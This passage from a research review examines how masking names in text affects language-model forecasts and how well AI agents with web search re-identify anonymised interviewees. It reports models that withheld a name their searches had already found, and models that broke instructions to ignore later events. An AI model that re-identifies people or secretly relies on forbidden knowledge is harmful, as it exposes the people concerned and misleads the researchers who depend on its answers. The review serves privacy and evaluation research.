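| Collected from the web | Before the cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | Before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Collected from the web | After the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 |
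| Thomson Reuters, large companies | After the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Returns before the cutoff rose with masking, even though removing look-ahead bias should have lowered them. Glasserman and Lin concluded that distraction had hurt returns more than look-ahead bias had helped them. Only the increase for Thomson Reuters headlines before the cutoff was statistically significant at the 5% level.

One proposed explanation for why masked headlines earned more is partly overconfidence, because company names sometimes led GPT-3.5 into bad trades it would otherwise have avoided. This fits the Thomson Reuters headlines from before the cutoff. Including the name turned a neutral answer into a wrong one for 5.0% of them, at an average loss of 138 basis points, while masking it did so for 1.6%, at an average loss of 91. For the web headlines, errors caused by the name lost more on average (242 basis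 points, compared with 97), but masking caused errors 12 times as often. Total losses from masking errors were therefore nearly five times as large, so overconfidence cannot explain why the masked web headlines earned more.

Distraction can also come from knowledge of later events. One headline reported that Pfizer would buy the drug company Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated this as bad news for Allergan when the headline included Allergan's name and as good news when the name was masked. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, then fell when the deal collapsed six months later. If the bad rating came from knowledge of the collapse, that knowledge made the short-term forecast wrong. Glasserman and Lin call this distraction because they use "look-ahead bias" only for knowledge of what happened immediately after the news.

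The total effect of showing the names is therefore

gain from names = look-ahead bias + evidence the mask would remove − distraction

Masking can appear to have no effect because opposing effects cancel out, as they would if look-ahead bias added 5 points to a forecasting score, useful knowledge added 2 and distraction subtracted 7. In *Track or Follow?*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between masked and unmasked versions of a trading system (a gap of 0.0008, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.017). They used news from after the model's documented cutoff, so look-ahead bias was probably small, but useful knowledge and distraction could still have cancelled out. A gap can also be small because the model recognises companies through the mask, which is probably why little changed when Dehkordi and colleagues put the names back into news from 2026.

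### A model of information loss

A name can affect how a sentence should be read. *Anonymization and Information Loss* gives the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer this suggests deeper trouble, while at a profitable technology company it may reflect careful cost management. Masking the company and the number makes the two announcements identical.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* sets out a simple model of what this costs. Let R be the score a model gives the raw text and A the score it gives the masked text, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

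A = ρR + u

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores and u is the part of the masked score that is unrelated to the raw one. The outcome the researchers want to predict is

Y = μ + βR + ε

where μ is a constant, β is the slope (how much the outcome changes when the raw score rises by one standard deviation) and ε is everything the scores cannot predict. The model assumes that the masked score adds nothing to what the raw score already reveals.

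If researchers use only the masked score, the slope becomes

Cov(Y, A) / Var(A) = β × Cov(R, ρR + u) = ρβ

because A and R both have a variance of 1, and u is unrelated to R. R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a score explains, depends on the square of the slope, so masking multiplies it by ρ². Suppose the raw score explains 10% of the variation and ρ is 0.7. The masked score will have 70% of the slope but explain only 4.9% of the variation, or 49% as much. None of this loss comes from look-ahead bias, but researchers who see only the weaker forecasts could easily think that it does.

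The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, on 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024. The model estimated the chance that S&P would downgrade each company's credit rating within a year, using the raw transcripts and two masked versions. For one version, a spaCy tagging model replaced names, numbers and places with codes. The other was made with up to three rounds of entity neutering.

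| Transcript | Companies GPT-4o mini could name when asked | Rise in downgrade probability per standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Names visible | 6.1 percentage points |
| Masked by spaCy | 66.9% | 4.7 points |
| Neutered | 9.0% | 4.9 points |

The language model could not have learned about these downgrades in training, so look-ahead bias cannot explain why the raw text worked better. The correlation between the raw and masked scores was about 0.90 for both masks, compared with 0.7 in the example. At that correlation, the predicted slope for the masked scores is about 5.5 points. The actual slopes were slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

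Random variation between runs is also unlikely to explain the difference. If the raw and masked scores were equally noisy measures of the same evidence, a regression that included both would give them similar slopes. Instead, the raw score had a slope of 7.3 points, while the spaCy score had a slope of −1.2, which was not significantly different from zero. The result for neutered transcripts was similar.

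The two masks reduced performance by about the same amount, although GPT-4o mini could still name two-thirds of the companies in the text masked with spaCy. If knowing which company was speaking had accounted for most of the raw text's advantage, the spaCy mask should have reduced performance less than the other mask did. Perhaps the model could name the companies when asked but did not do so while assessing their credit. The spaCy mask also replaced more of the text, about 19% compared with 12%, and so removed more of the evidence other than the company's identity.

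The researchers found a similar pattern with two other OpenAI models and when they used sentiment to predict share returns. In the returns test, the slope on the masked score fell to about a third of its size when they added the raw score, but it did not disappear, so the assumption that masked text adds nothing does not hold for every task. The extra information could come from removing distracting details or from averaging two noisy scores.

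### Missing evidence and changed readings

To find out which details mattered, the researchers masked the transcripts again but left one type of detail visible each time. The slope rose from 4.7 points to 5.8 with either numbers (including dates) or the names of people and organisations visible, recovering 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost. It reached only 4.9 with places and 5.1 with everything else, such as products and laws. The gains from numbers and names add up to more than the total loss, so the two must partly provide the same information. Both were also much more common in the transcripts than places or products, so the test does not show that one number matters more than one place.

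Masking could weaken a forecast by hiding a relevant passage or by changing how the model interprets a passage that is still there. To separate these effects, the researchers had GPT-4o mini score each company on ten factors that S&P uses in its ratings, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote the passage that best supported each score. They matched the quotes from the raw and masked transcripts, ignoring names and numbers.

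The model found nearly as many reasons in the masked transcripts, about 18,200 compared with 19,000, but often quoted different passages. For competitive position, it kept the same passage for only 34% of its original reasons after spaCy masking and 30% after neutering. Some of this change may be random, since the transcripts average about 9,500 tokens and a model asked twice about the same one could pick different quotes. A second run on the raw transcripts would show how much of the change is random.

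Even when the model quoted the same passage, it often assessed that passage differently. After spaCy masking, its average risk scores for cash flow, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity rose by roughly three to four percentage points. The forecasts became less useful for telling companies apart because the scores changed by different amounts for different companies. An equal rise for every company would not have had this effect.

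The researchers divided the loss between displaced evidence and altered readings by averaging the drop each change caused when it was added first and when it was added second. In a hypothetical example, the raw scores explain 10% of the variation in downgrades. They explain 9% if only the evidence changes, 8% if only the readings change and 6% if both do. Displaced evidence lowers the figure by 1 point if it is added first (10 − 9) and by 2 if it is added second (8 − 6), an average of 1.5. Altered readings lower it by 2 or 3 points, an average of 2.5. In the real data, displaced evidence accounted for about 41% of the loss and altered readings for about 59%, whichever mask the researchers used. A better mask could therefore preserve every relevant sentence and still lose information if the model can't interpret those sentences without the name or the figures.

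The researchers also propose a measure of how much damage a mask did to each document:

gap = |A/ρ − R|

If a transcript's raw score is 1, its masked score is 0.45 and ρ is 0.9, the gap is 0.5. Masked scores predicted downgrades less well when the gap was large. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap reduced the slope by 37% for the spaCy mask and 24% for neutering. Researchers can calculate the gap before they know the outcomes, so it could help them find documents that need a gentler mask. But random variation or the successful removal of bias from older documents can also produce a large gap.

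### When masking breaks the question

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) measured information loss on a wider range of tasks. Five models answered 6,210 questions from eleven standard tests, both in their original wording and with consistent codes replacing names and other details. A program then turned the codes back into the original words for scoring.

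Most scores fell by a few points, but GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB, a test of answering questions from supplied documents. RGB's prompts contained an average of 35 different names or other masked details. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, scores rose for four of the five models, in one case from 0.70 to 0.78. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names can trigger false associations, which would be a form of distraction.

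Their examples show that the mask often damaged the questions. In a question about solar eclipses, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location codes, so the model could not tell which answer was right. Another question said that the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40 and asked what had happened to its value. With both figures hidden, nobody could have answered it. In a medical question, the mask hid three of the four answer options. GPT-4o mini chose the only readable one and got full marks, although the reference answer was one of the hidden options.

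Such errors make changes in the scores hard to interpret, including the improvement on TruthfulQA. The tests are also public, so a model might do worse on a masked question because it no longer recalls a memorised answer. This could partly explain why the two models with the highest average scores had the largest average drops, although higher scores also have more room to fall.

The choice of mask affected how much information remained. On MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when consistent codes replaced the names, 0.58 when general categories such as "city" replaced them, and 0.52 when every name became the same marker. Categories and repeated markers prevented the model from telling one person or place from another. Warning the model that the text was masked made no consistent difference.

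### Comparing data from before and after the cutoff

If look-ahead bias inflates a model's forecasts, they should be more accurate for events before its knowledge cutoff than for later ones. *Anonymization and Information Loss* represents the score that researchers observe as

observed score = S + γPε

Here S is the score without look-ahead bias. P is 1 for documents from before the cutoff and 0 for later ones, and ε is the part of the outcome that the text could not have revealed. γ measures how much of that part the model has memorized. If γ is above zero, the score will have a steeper slope before the cutoff. If only the raw score has this extra slope, the mask has probably removed look-ahead bias. If neither score has it, any advantage of the raw text more likely comes from evidence the mask removed.

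The researchers added calls from the year before the cutoff and found no significant extra slope for the raw score or either masked score. But the test was weak because the forecasts covered twelve months. If the calls were spread evenly over that year, about half of the forecast period came after the cutoff. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three-month forecasts, which put about seven-eighths of the forecast period before the cutoff, and again found no significant extra slope. The estimates were also imprecise. The twelve-month results are consistent with an extra slope of more than 2 points, over a third of the raw score's slope.

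The method also assumes that only the model's knowledge changed at the cutoff. That assumption failed when Gao and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with a cutoff of December 2023, to predict share returns from headlines. Before the cutoff, a change from neutral to good news predicted a 0.21% higher return the next day, and in 2024 it predicted a 0.44% higher return. Look-ahead bias would have made the difference larger before the cutoff, so the headlines, the market or the sample must have changed.

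Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the gain from including names before and after the cutoff, because a market change that affects masked and unmasked forecasts equally cancels out. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 300 healthcare companies in *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*. They gave GPT-5.4 mini the same data on each company, once with names and dates and once without, and had it predict how the company's shares would rank over the next year. They then measured the rank correlation between its forecasts and actual returns.

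| Period of returns | Gain from names before the cutoff | Gain from names after the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Twelve months | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.017 |

Over three months, the names helped almost only before the cutoff, which suggests that the model remembered outcomes despite instructions not to use outside knowledge. The difference over twelve months was larger but not statistically significant. Fu and colleagues had only five to ten months of data from after the cutoff, and some of those returns began before it, so the model could have remembered part of those outcomes too. That would make the test understate look-ahead bias.

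Another way to isolate look-ahead bias is to keep the text unchanged and vary the model's training cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares versions of several models with and without access to later information. For DatedGPT itself, a simulated portfolio returned 28.3 basis points without later information and 33.0 with it. Since both versions read the same text, the difference cannot come from evidence removed by masking, although it could come from other differences in training.

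### Measuring what a model remembers

Researchers can also ask a model about an outcome without giving it any text to analyse. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 only a company's name, ticker and a date, and asked whether its shares had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They define its *lookahead propensity* as

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

where each P is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. A value near 1 means that the model is confident it knows what happened, and a value near 0 means that it would answer "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The shares had risen by as much as 318% that day. Across 7,806 questions about 2024, after the cutoff, LAP never exceeded 0.0001.

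A confident answer could still be a wrong guess, so the researchers compared the answers with actual returns. The model's recall predicted returns for the half of cases with higher LAP but not for the other half. The model had therefore retained information about some outcomes.

To find out whether this memory affected forecasts, they tested whether headlines predicted returns better when LAP was high. A change from neutral to good news predicted a 0.14% higher return when LAP was 0 and a 0.30% higher return when it was 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by 32% of its average strength. When the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending, the increase was 12%. Neither effect was significant after the cutoff.

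These effects would probably have disappeared after the cutoff even without look-ahead bias, although Gao and colleagues present their disappearance as evidence of it. LAP was close to zero for every company after the cutoff, so there were no high values to compare with low ones. Before the cutoff, a high LAP may also mark days with major news, when a model could predict returns better from headlines even with no memory of the outcome. The recall test is good evidence that the model remembers outcomes, but the evidence that memory improved its forecasts is weaker.

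Researchers could also use the method to check a mask. They would measure LAP with the real names and then test whether masked forecasts are more accurate when LAP is high. If they are, the language model may be recognising companies and using what it remembers. Gao and colleagues describe masking as ineffective, but they did not test masked text. Their conclusion follows from a model in which a mask cannot reduce the effect of memory.

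### Whether the gap sets a limit on bias

Engelberg and colleagues, who developed entity neutering, report in the abstract posted by the University of Chile that sentiment from raw and neutered articles predicted returns about equally well. They treat the remaining difference as an upper bound on look-ahead bias.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* argues that masked and unmasked answers can also differ because masking removes evidence. The gap between their scores can still serve as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. If remembered outcomes add 3 points to a forecasting score and the removed evidence adds 2, the gap is 5 points, which is more than the bias. The paper's objection applies to researchers who attribute the whole gap to look-ahead bias.

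Distraction is a more serious problem for the upper bound. If remembered outcomes add 5 points to the gap, lost evidence adds 1 and distraction subtracts 4, the gap is only 2 points although the bias is 5. The bound can also be too low if the model recognises companies through the mask, because the masked forecasts then benefit from memory too. Engelberg and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing only articles whose companies the models failed to identify.

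Researchers can test for distraction by checking whether names make forecasts worse after the model's cutoff. But this test would miss distraction caused by knowledge of later events, as may have happened with Allergan, because the model doesn't know what happened after its cutoff.

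## Stronger masks, and readers that know less

Readers can often recognise a target through a mask, so some researchers have built masks that change much more than names. Others leave the data unchanged and try to limit what the reader remembers.

### Rewriting against an attacker

Entity neutering rewrites a news article until a model can no longer name the company. The same approach is harder to use against an attacker that can search the web, because a full search after every rewrite would be slow and expensive. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, describe AURA, a method for masking interviews that searches the web only once, at the start:

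1. **List the risky details.** A model with web search reads the interview and lists what could identify the speaker. The list has eight standard attributes, such as age, location and occupation, plus details specific to that interview.
2. **Find the wording.** A model without search infers these attributes from the text, then rewrites the text to prevent the inference. It repeats this until it can infer nothing more or reaches a limit. Comparing the result with the original shows which passages carried the clues.
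3. **Replace those passages.** AURA returns to the original and drafts several sets of replacements for these passages only. It rules out drafts that are still too specific if it can, then picks the one that reveals least. The loss of useful content only breaks ties.

In an invented example, a speaker who works on "tabletop interferometry" becomes someone who studies noise in "sensitive measurement equipment".

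To test AURA, the researchers ran Li's earlier attack on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and kept the 53 that the attack matched to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Three models with web search then attacked masked versions of these interviews. To measure information loss, the researchers paired each fact about a speaker's background with each fact about how the speaker used AI. A pair counted as preserved only if another model could recover both facts from the masked text. In the AURA rows below, GPT-4.1 did the rewriting.

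| Mask | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Fact pairs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a program that removes names | 26 of 53 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Earlier rewriting loop, eight attributes | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
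| AURA, with details specific to the interview | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |

Most of AURA's added protection came from the longer list of details. When AURA used only the eight standard attributes, the attackers made 32 correct identifications across the three tests, almost the same as the 33 for the earlier loop. Adding details specific to the interview cut this to 10. AURA's method of replacing passages mainly helped preserve information. The share of fact pairs that survived was 6.4 percentage points higher than with the earlier loop (95% interval 0.1 to 12.7).

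Almost all of the loss was in facts about the speakers' backgrounds. The full version of AURA preserved 96.4% of the facts about how people used AI but only 70.3% of the facts about who they were. It would therefore suit a study of how people use AI better than a comparison of physicists with chemists.

*Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that such rewriting loops are prone to "utility collapse" on smaller local models. AURA avoided this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that researchers can run on their own machines. With that model, 76.0% of the fact pairs survived, and each attacker identified zero to seven of the speakers.

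The sample is small, so even zero out of 53 is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.7%. The attackers were also weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But the researchers chose these interviews because an attack had already succeeded on them, so the rates should be lower for typical interviews.

### False clues and gaps

A mask can replace a clue with a false one instead of removing it. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidates and three independent clues, each of which fits one person in ten. Together, the clues leave about one candidate. Deleting one clue leaves about ten candidates, including the right person, but falsifying one makes an attacker who trusts all three rule that person out.

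Falsifying a clue works less well when there are many others. If the mask falsifies one clue out of ten, the right person still fits the other nine, and probably nobody else fits nearly as many.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, compared masks that insert false clues with masks that leave gaps. They had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew who each interview was based on. They tested the masks on 143 interviews whose subjects had been identified by at least one of 12 attackers. The attackers were different models and settings, and 11 of them had web search.

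| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names removed | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Names removed and text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Risky passages deleted | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Risky details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Inserting false details worked about as well as deleting passages and changed a third as much text. But the comparison favours false details, because the researchers placed them using a list of facts about each person, while a small trained model predicted which passages to delete.

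The averages also don't show that the better mask varied with the attacker's strength. Six attackers identified the speaker in more than 90% of the unmasked interviews, and false details worked better than gaps against five of them. Gaps worked better against all six weaker attackers. Perhaps the stronger models followed up more of the clues, including the false ones. Several models with step-by-step reasoning flagged contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. In 99 of the 143 interviews, at least one attacker still identified the speaker.

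To disguise a company, researchers can take the false clues from other companies' texts. Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, used 35 earnings calls from the first quarter of 2018 by companies in the information sector. They removed company and executive names, divided the calls into 1,819 passages and looked for pairs of similar passages from different companies. They then swapped the names of other organisations and products between the two passages. Each name still appears as often in the whole collection as before, but beside different clues.

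One swap involved Cadence and Synopsys, rival makers of chip-design software. It put "IC Validator", a Synopsys product, into the Cadence passage and "Xilinx", the name of a company that had worked with Cadence, into the Synopsys passage. Both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified each company as the other.

Across all swapped passages, Gemini's identification rate fell from 93.4% to 60.2% and GPT-4o's from 88.8% to 56.4%. But Greve and Sablica ran out of valid pairs after swapping about 4% of the passages. About two of the 52 passages in an average call changed, so a reader with the whole call could identify the company from the other 50. They measured how much the swaps changed the text's general meaning but did not test whether a reader would reach the same conclusions from the swapped text.

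As with other realistic substitutes, a reader that mistakes Cadence for Synopsys may judge Cadence by what it remembers about Synopsys.

### Differential privacy

None of these masks comes with a guarantee against new attackers. *Differential privacy* gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from the masked data, whatever their background knowledge. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, explain how it applies to text. A program M that randomly alters data satisfies the local form of the guarantee if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output z,

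P(M(x) = z) / P(M(x′) = z) ≤ e^ε

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is, and a smaller ε gives more protection. When ε is 1, no output is more than 2.7 times as likely to come from one input as from another.

The protection depends on what counts as an input. Many methods for text treat each word as a separate input and replace it with a randomly chosen word, often one with a similar meaning. They usually relax the limit for words with very different meanings. The values of ε add up over a document, so a 200-word report with ε = 1 per word has ε = 200 overall. Since e²⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁷, this guarantees almost no protection for the report as a whole.

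Applying ε = 1 to the whole report would protect the company's identity but prevent a useful analysis, because the limit applies to any answer based on the output. Suppose a reader calls a failing dairy "safe" 20% of the time and "risky" 80%. It can call a healthy dairy "safe" at most 2.7 times as often, or 54% of the time, so it must call the healthy dairy "risky" at least 46% of the time.

Meisenbacher and colleagues tested whether language models can undo word-level changes. They gave each model three pairs of altered and original texts as examples, then asked it to restore other altered texts. On Yelp reviews altered at an average of ε = 1 per word, GPT-4o mini's restorations raised the similarity in meaning to the originals from 0.42 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match.

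The effect on the authors' anonymity was mixed. A classifier trained on original reviews by the same ten authors scored 95% on unaltered reviews and 43% on altered ones. It scored 58% on versions restored by Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 33% on those restored by GPT-4o mini, which may have replaced some of the authors' style with its own. But a classifier trained on altered reviews scored 83% on altered reviews that had not been restored, so the method gave authors little protection from an attacker who knew how it worked.

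Li and colleagues also tried differential privacy on their 53 interviews. With ε = 10 per token, the attackers identified nobody, but none of the fact pairs survived. One altered passage included the words "compassion anderson hz vascular". With ε = 100, the attackers identified between 3 and 13 speakers and 55.2% of the pairs survived, fewer than with AURA. Even ε = 10 is a weak formal guarantee, because it allows one output to be about 22,000 times as likely under one token as under another, so the attackers probably failed because the text was unreadable.

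### Properties that run through a whole text

Some information, such as sentiment, is not tied to particular words that a mask could replace. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024) asked language models to remove the sentiment from texts while preserving the other content. Machine-learning classifiers could still detect the sentiment afterwards, and human annotators also struggled to remove it while preserving the rest.

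The sentence about Tarnwick's 12% fall in revenue shows why this is hard. It has no emotional language to delete, and the fact itself is bad news. A reviewer's specialism is also hard to hide, because it affects every comment in a review. Hiding such a property completely may require removing content that the reader needs.

### Telling the reader to ignore what it knows

Researchers often simply tell a model to ignore anything that happened after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) check whether models obey. In one example, they tell the model that today is 15 May 2005, give it recent figures for US growth, inflation and interest rates, and ask for the interest rate a year later. They also tell it to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from those figures. A second prompt has the same figures and cutoff but gives today's date as 15 February 2030. A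 model that obeys should make similar forecasts in both cases.

The researchers used figures from 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025 and collected 100 forecasts per prompt. Three open models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. With the figures from November 2008, the models' answers usually pointed to a recession when the prompt gave the real date, but put more emphasis on inflation when it gave 2030. DeepSeek's case for a recession often sounded reasonable and sometimes mentioned no forbidden events.

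A model could also fail because it treats dates differently for some other reason. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for various dates after the models' release. These forecasts usually differed much less, although some of Qwen's growth forecasts varied with the season.

Failing this test doesn't prove that a model used knowledge of the future. A model that recalled events from 2007 when forecasting from 2008 would break the three-year rule, but a real forecaster in 2008 would have known about them too. The models also failed a second version in which the cutoff matched the forecast date, but that result could reflect ordinary knowledge of the period. Individual answers provide clearer evidence, such as a forecast dated August 2008 in which Qwen cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

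A model can also obey an instruction not to identify someone without being blind to who they are. When Wen and Li told the attacking models to protect privacy, the average identification rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, although the right name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews.

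### Training a reader on less

Training a language model only on earlier text is a more reliable way to keep later events from it. Researchers would test forecasts for 2008 with a model whose training data end in 2007, and forecasts for 2009 with a newer one. Eliseev and Seleznev cite a series of such models by He and colleagues (2025), but note that repeated training is costly and that such models are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones.

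The dates of the training texts also have to be right. A web page dated 2006 but updated in 2010 could reveal the financial crisis. Even with perfect dates, this method hides only later events, so it does not prevent identification or distraction.

Researchers can also remove names from the training data. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did this for *Knowledgeless Language Models*, using a tagging program to replace the names of people, places and organisations with codes such as PERSON184. Each name kept its code within a document but not across documents, so the model could not collect facts about one person from many sources. The researchers trained models from scratch on this text, alongside ordinary models of the same size trained on the original text.

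| Test, with a model of 3 billion parameters | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA questions, no supporting text | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| SQuAD questions, no supporting text | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD questions, with supporting text | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| Natural Questions, with supporting text | 22.1% | 26.9% |

The models trained without names remembered very little but used supporting text slightly better. However, the drop in recall may be exaggerated, because the researchers' procedure also replaces names in the questions. If they followed it in the tests without supporting text, a question about Barack Obama's birthplace would have referred only to a numbered person, and no model could have answered it from memory.

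This training may also leave in the model the knowledge that matters most for blinding. Suppose a training article reports that COMPANY3 recalled its oat yoghurt in March 2019 and recovered by the summer. The model can still learn that this recall ended well, and could use this when it reads a masked report about Tarnwick. The researchers left dates and numbers in place, and the tagging program missed 10% to 13% of names. They did not test whether the models could recognise masked records. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work at the scale of leading models.

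### Subtracting what the reader remembers

It may be possible to reduce the influence of memory without retraining. Before a language model picks each word, it gives every possible word a score, called a *logit*. FinCAD, a method that Li, Wang and Ma (2026) describe in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, calculates these scores twice. One prompt contains the financial data. The other leaves the data out and encourages the model to recall what happened to the stock. FinCAD then combines the two:

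adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

The number α controls how much memory to subtract. Suppose "buy" scores 2 and "sell" scores 1 with the data, which gives "buy" a 73% chance if these are the only options. From memory alone, "buy" scores 3 and "sell" scores 0. If α is 0.5, the adjusted score for "buy" is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The adjusted score for "sell" is also 1.5, so the chance of "buy" falls to 50%.

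FinCAD sets α separately for each stock and date by asking the model whether the share price went up or down afterwards. It subtracts more when the model is unusually confident about that date. If the model is equally confident about every date, its confidence probably reflects a general view of the company, which FinCAD does not try to remove. The method therefore targets look-ahead bias but may not reduce distraction.

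The researchers tested FinCAD on simulated trades based on share prices. Trading Nvidia from 2010 to 2020, Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. For 2025, after the model's cutoff, FinCAD made no difference. This pattern is consistent with FinCAD removing look-ahead bias, but the lower returns could also mean that it harmed the model's analysis.

A better test is whether the correction makes past results better predictors of later ones. The researchers ranked 11 models by how well they traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500, first in 2010–2020 and then in 2025. The average rank correlation between the two periods was 0.78 without a correction and 0.85 with FinCAD. It was 0.55 when they masked names and tickers, and 0.48 when they told the models more firmly to ignore later events. The evidence for FinCAD is still weak, because the later ranking covers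 only one year and the improvement disappears without Qwen2.5-14B.

The method requires access to the model's raw scores and nearly doubles the calculations per word. The researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On general tests, the average change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 4.3, and one model lost 21.3 points on a maths test.

### Waiting for new data

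Researchers can also avoid look-ahead bias by using only data newer than the model, provided the model cannot search for the outcome. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend using data from after the model's release, because stated knowledge cutoffs are often vague.

The main drawback is the small sample size. Suppose a model predicts whether growth will rise or fall and is right about half the time. Measuring its accuracy to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 independent forecasts (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1²), or 24 years of quarterly forecasts.

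Trading tests face the same problem. Researchers often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its annual return above a risk-free investment divided by the volatility of that return. A ratio of 0.6 would take about 11 years to distinguish from zero at the 5% level, since (1.96 / 0.6)² is 10.7. Testing hundreds of companies at once helps less than hundreds of independent tests would, because share prices tend to move together.

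By the time enough data exist, the model may be out of date. Eliseev and Seleznev note that the ten best models on a popular ranking site are rarely more than two months old. A model's background knowledge also becomes less relevant over time, so its accuracy soon after release may not last. New data do not hide a company's identity either.

### How the methods compare

The results below come from different tests, so their percentages can't be used to rank them. For example, AURA was tested against attackers with web search, on interviews chosen because they were easy to identify, while the name-swapping test covered only the passages that had changed.

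| Method | Target | Tested against | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with AURA | Interviewee | Three models with web search | 0 to 7 of 53 identified, compared with 26 to 40 after name removal | 24% to 31% of fact pairs lost |
| False details | Interviewee | 12 attackers, 11 with web search | Identification fell from 75% to 34% | The text contains false facts |
| Name swapping | Company | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Identification fell from about 90% to 56–60% in swapped passages | False associations, and few passages can be swapped |
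| Word-level differential privacy, ε = 30 | Individual words | Three models with web search | 0 to 2 of 53 identified | 86% of fact pairs lost |
| Removing sentiment | Sentiment | Trained classifiers | Sentiment still detectable | Other content is hard to preserve |
| Instructions to ignore later events | Later events | Real and fake dates | All three models failed | Little effort, but unreliable |
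| Date-limited training | Later events | No attacker needed if all dates are correct | Later events absent from training | Repeated training and much smaller models |
| Training without names | Facts linked to names | Questions without supporting text | Accuracy fell from 40% to 4% on LAMA | Training from scratch, so far only for small models |
| Subtracting memory with FinCAD | Remembered outcomes | Rankings of 11 models before and after the cutoff | Correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.85 | Access to raw scores, and lower accuracy for some models |
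| Data newer than the model | Outcomes | No attacker needed without search | Outcomes absent from training | Small samples and long waits |
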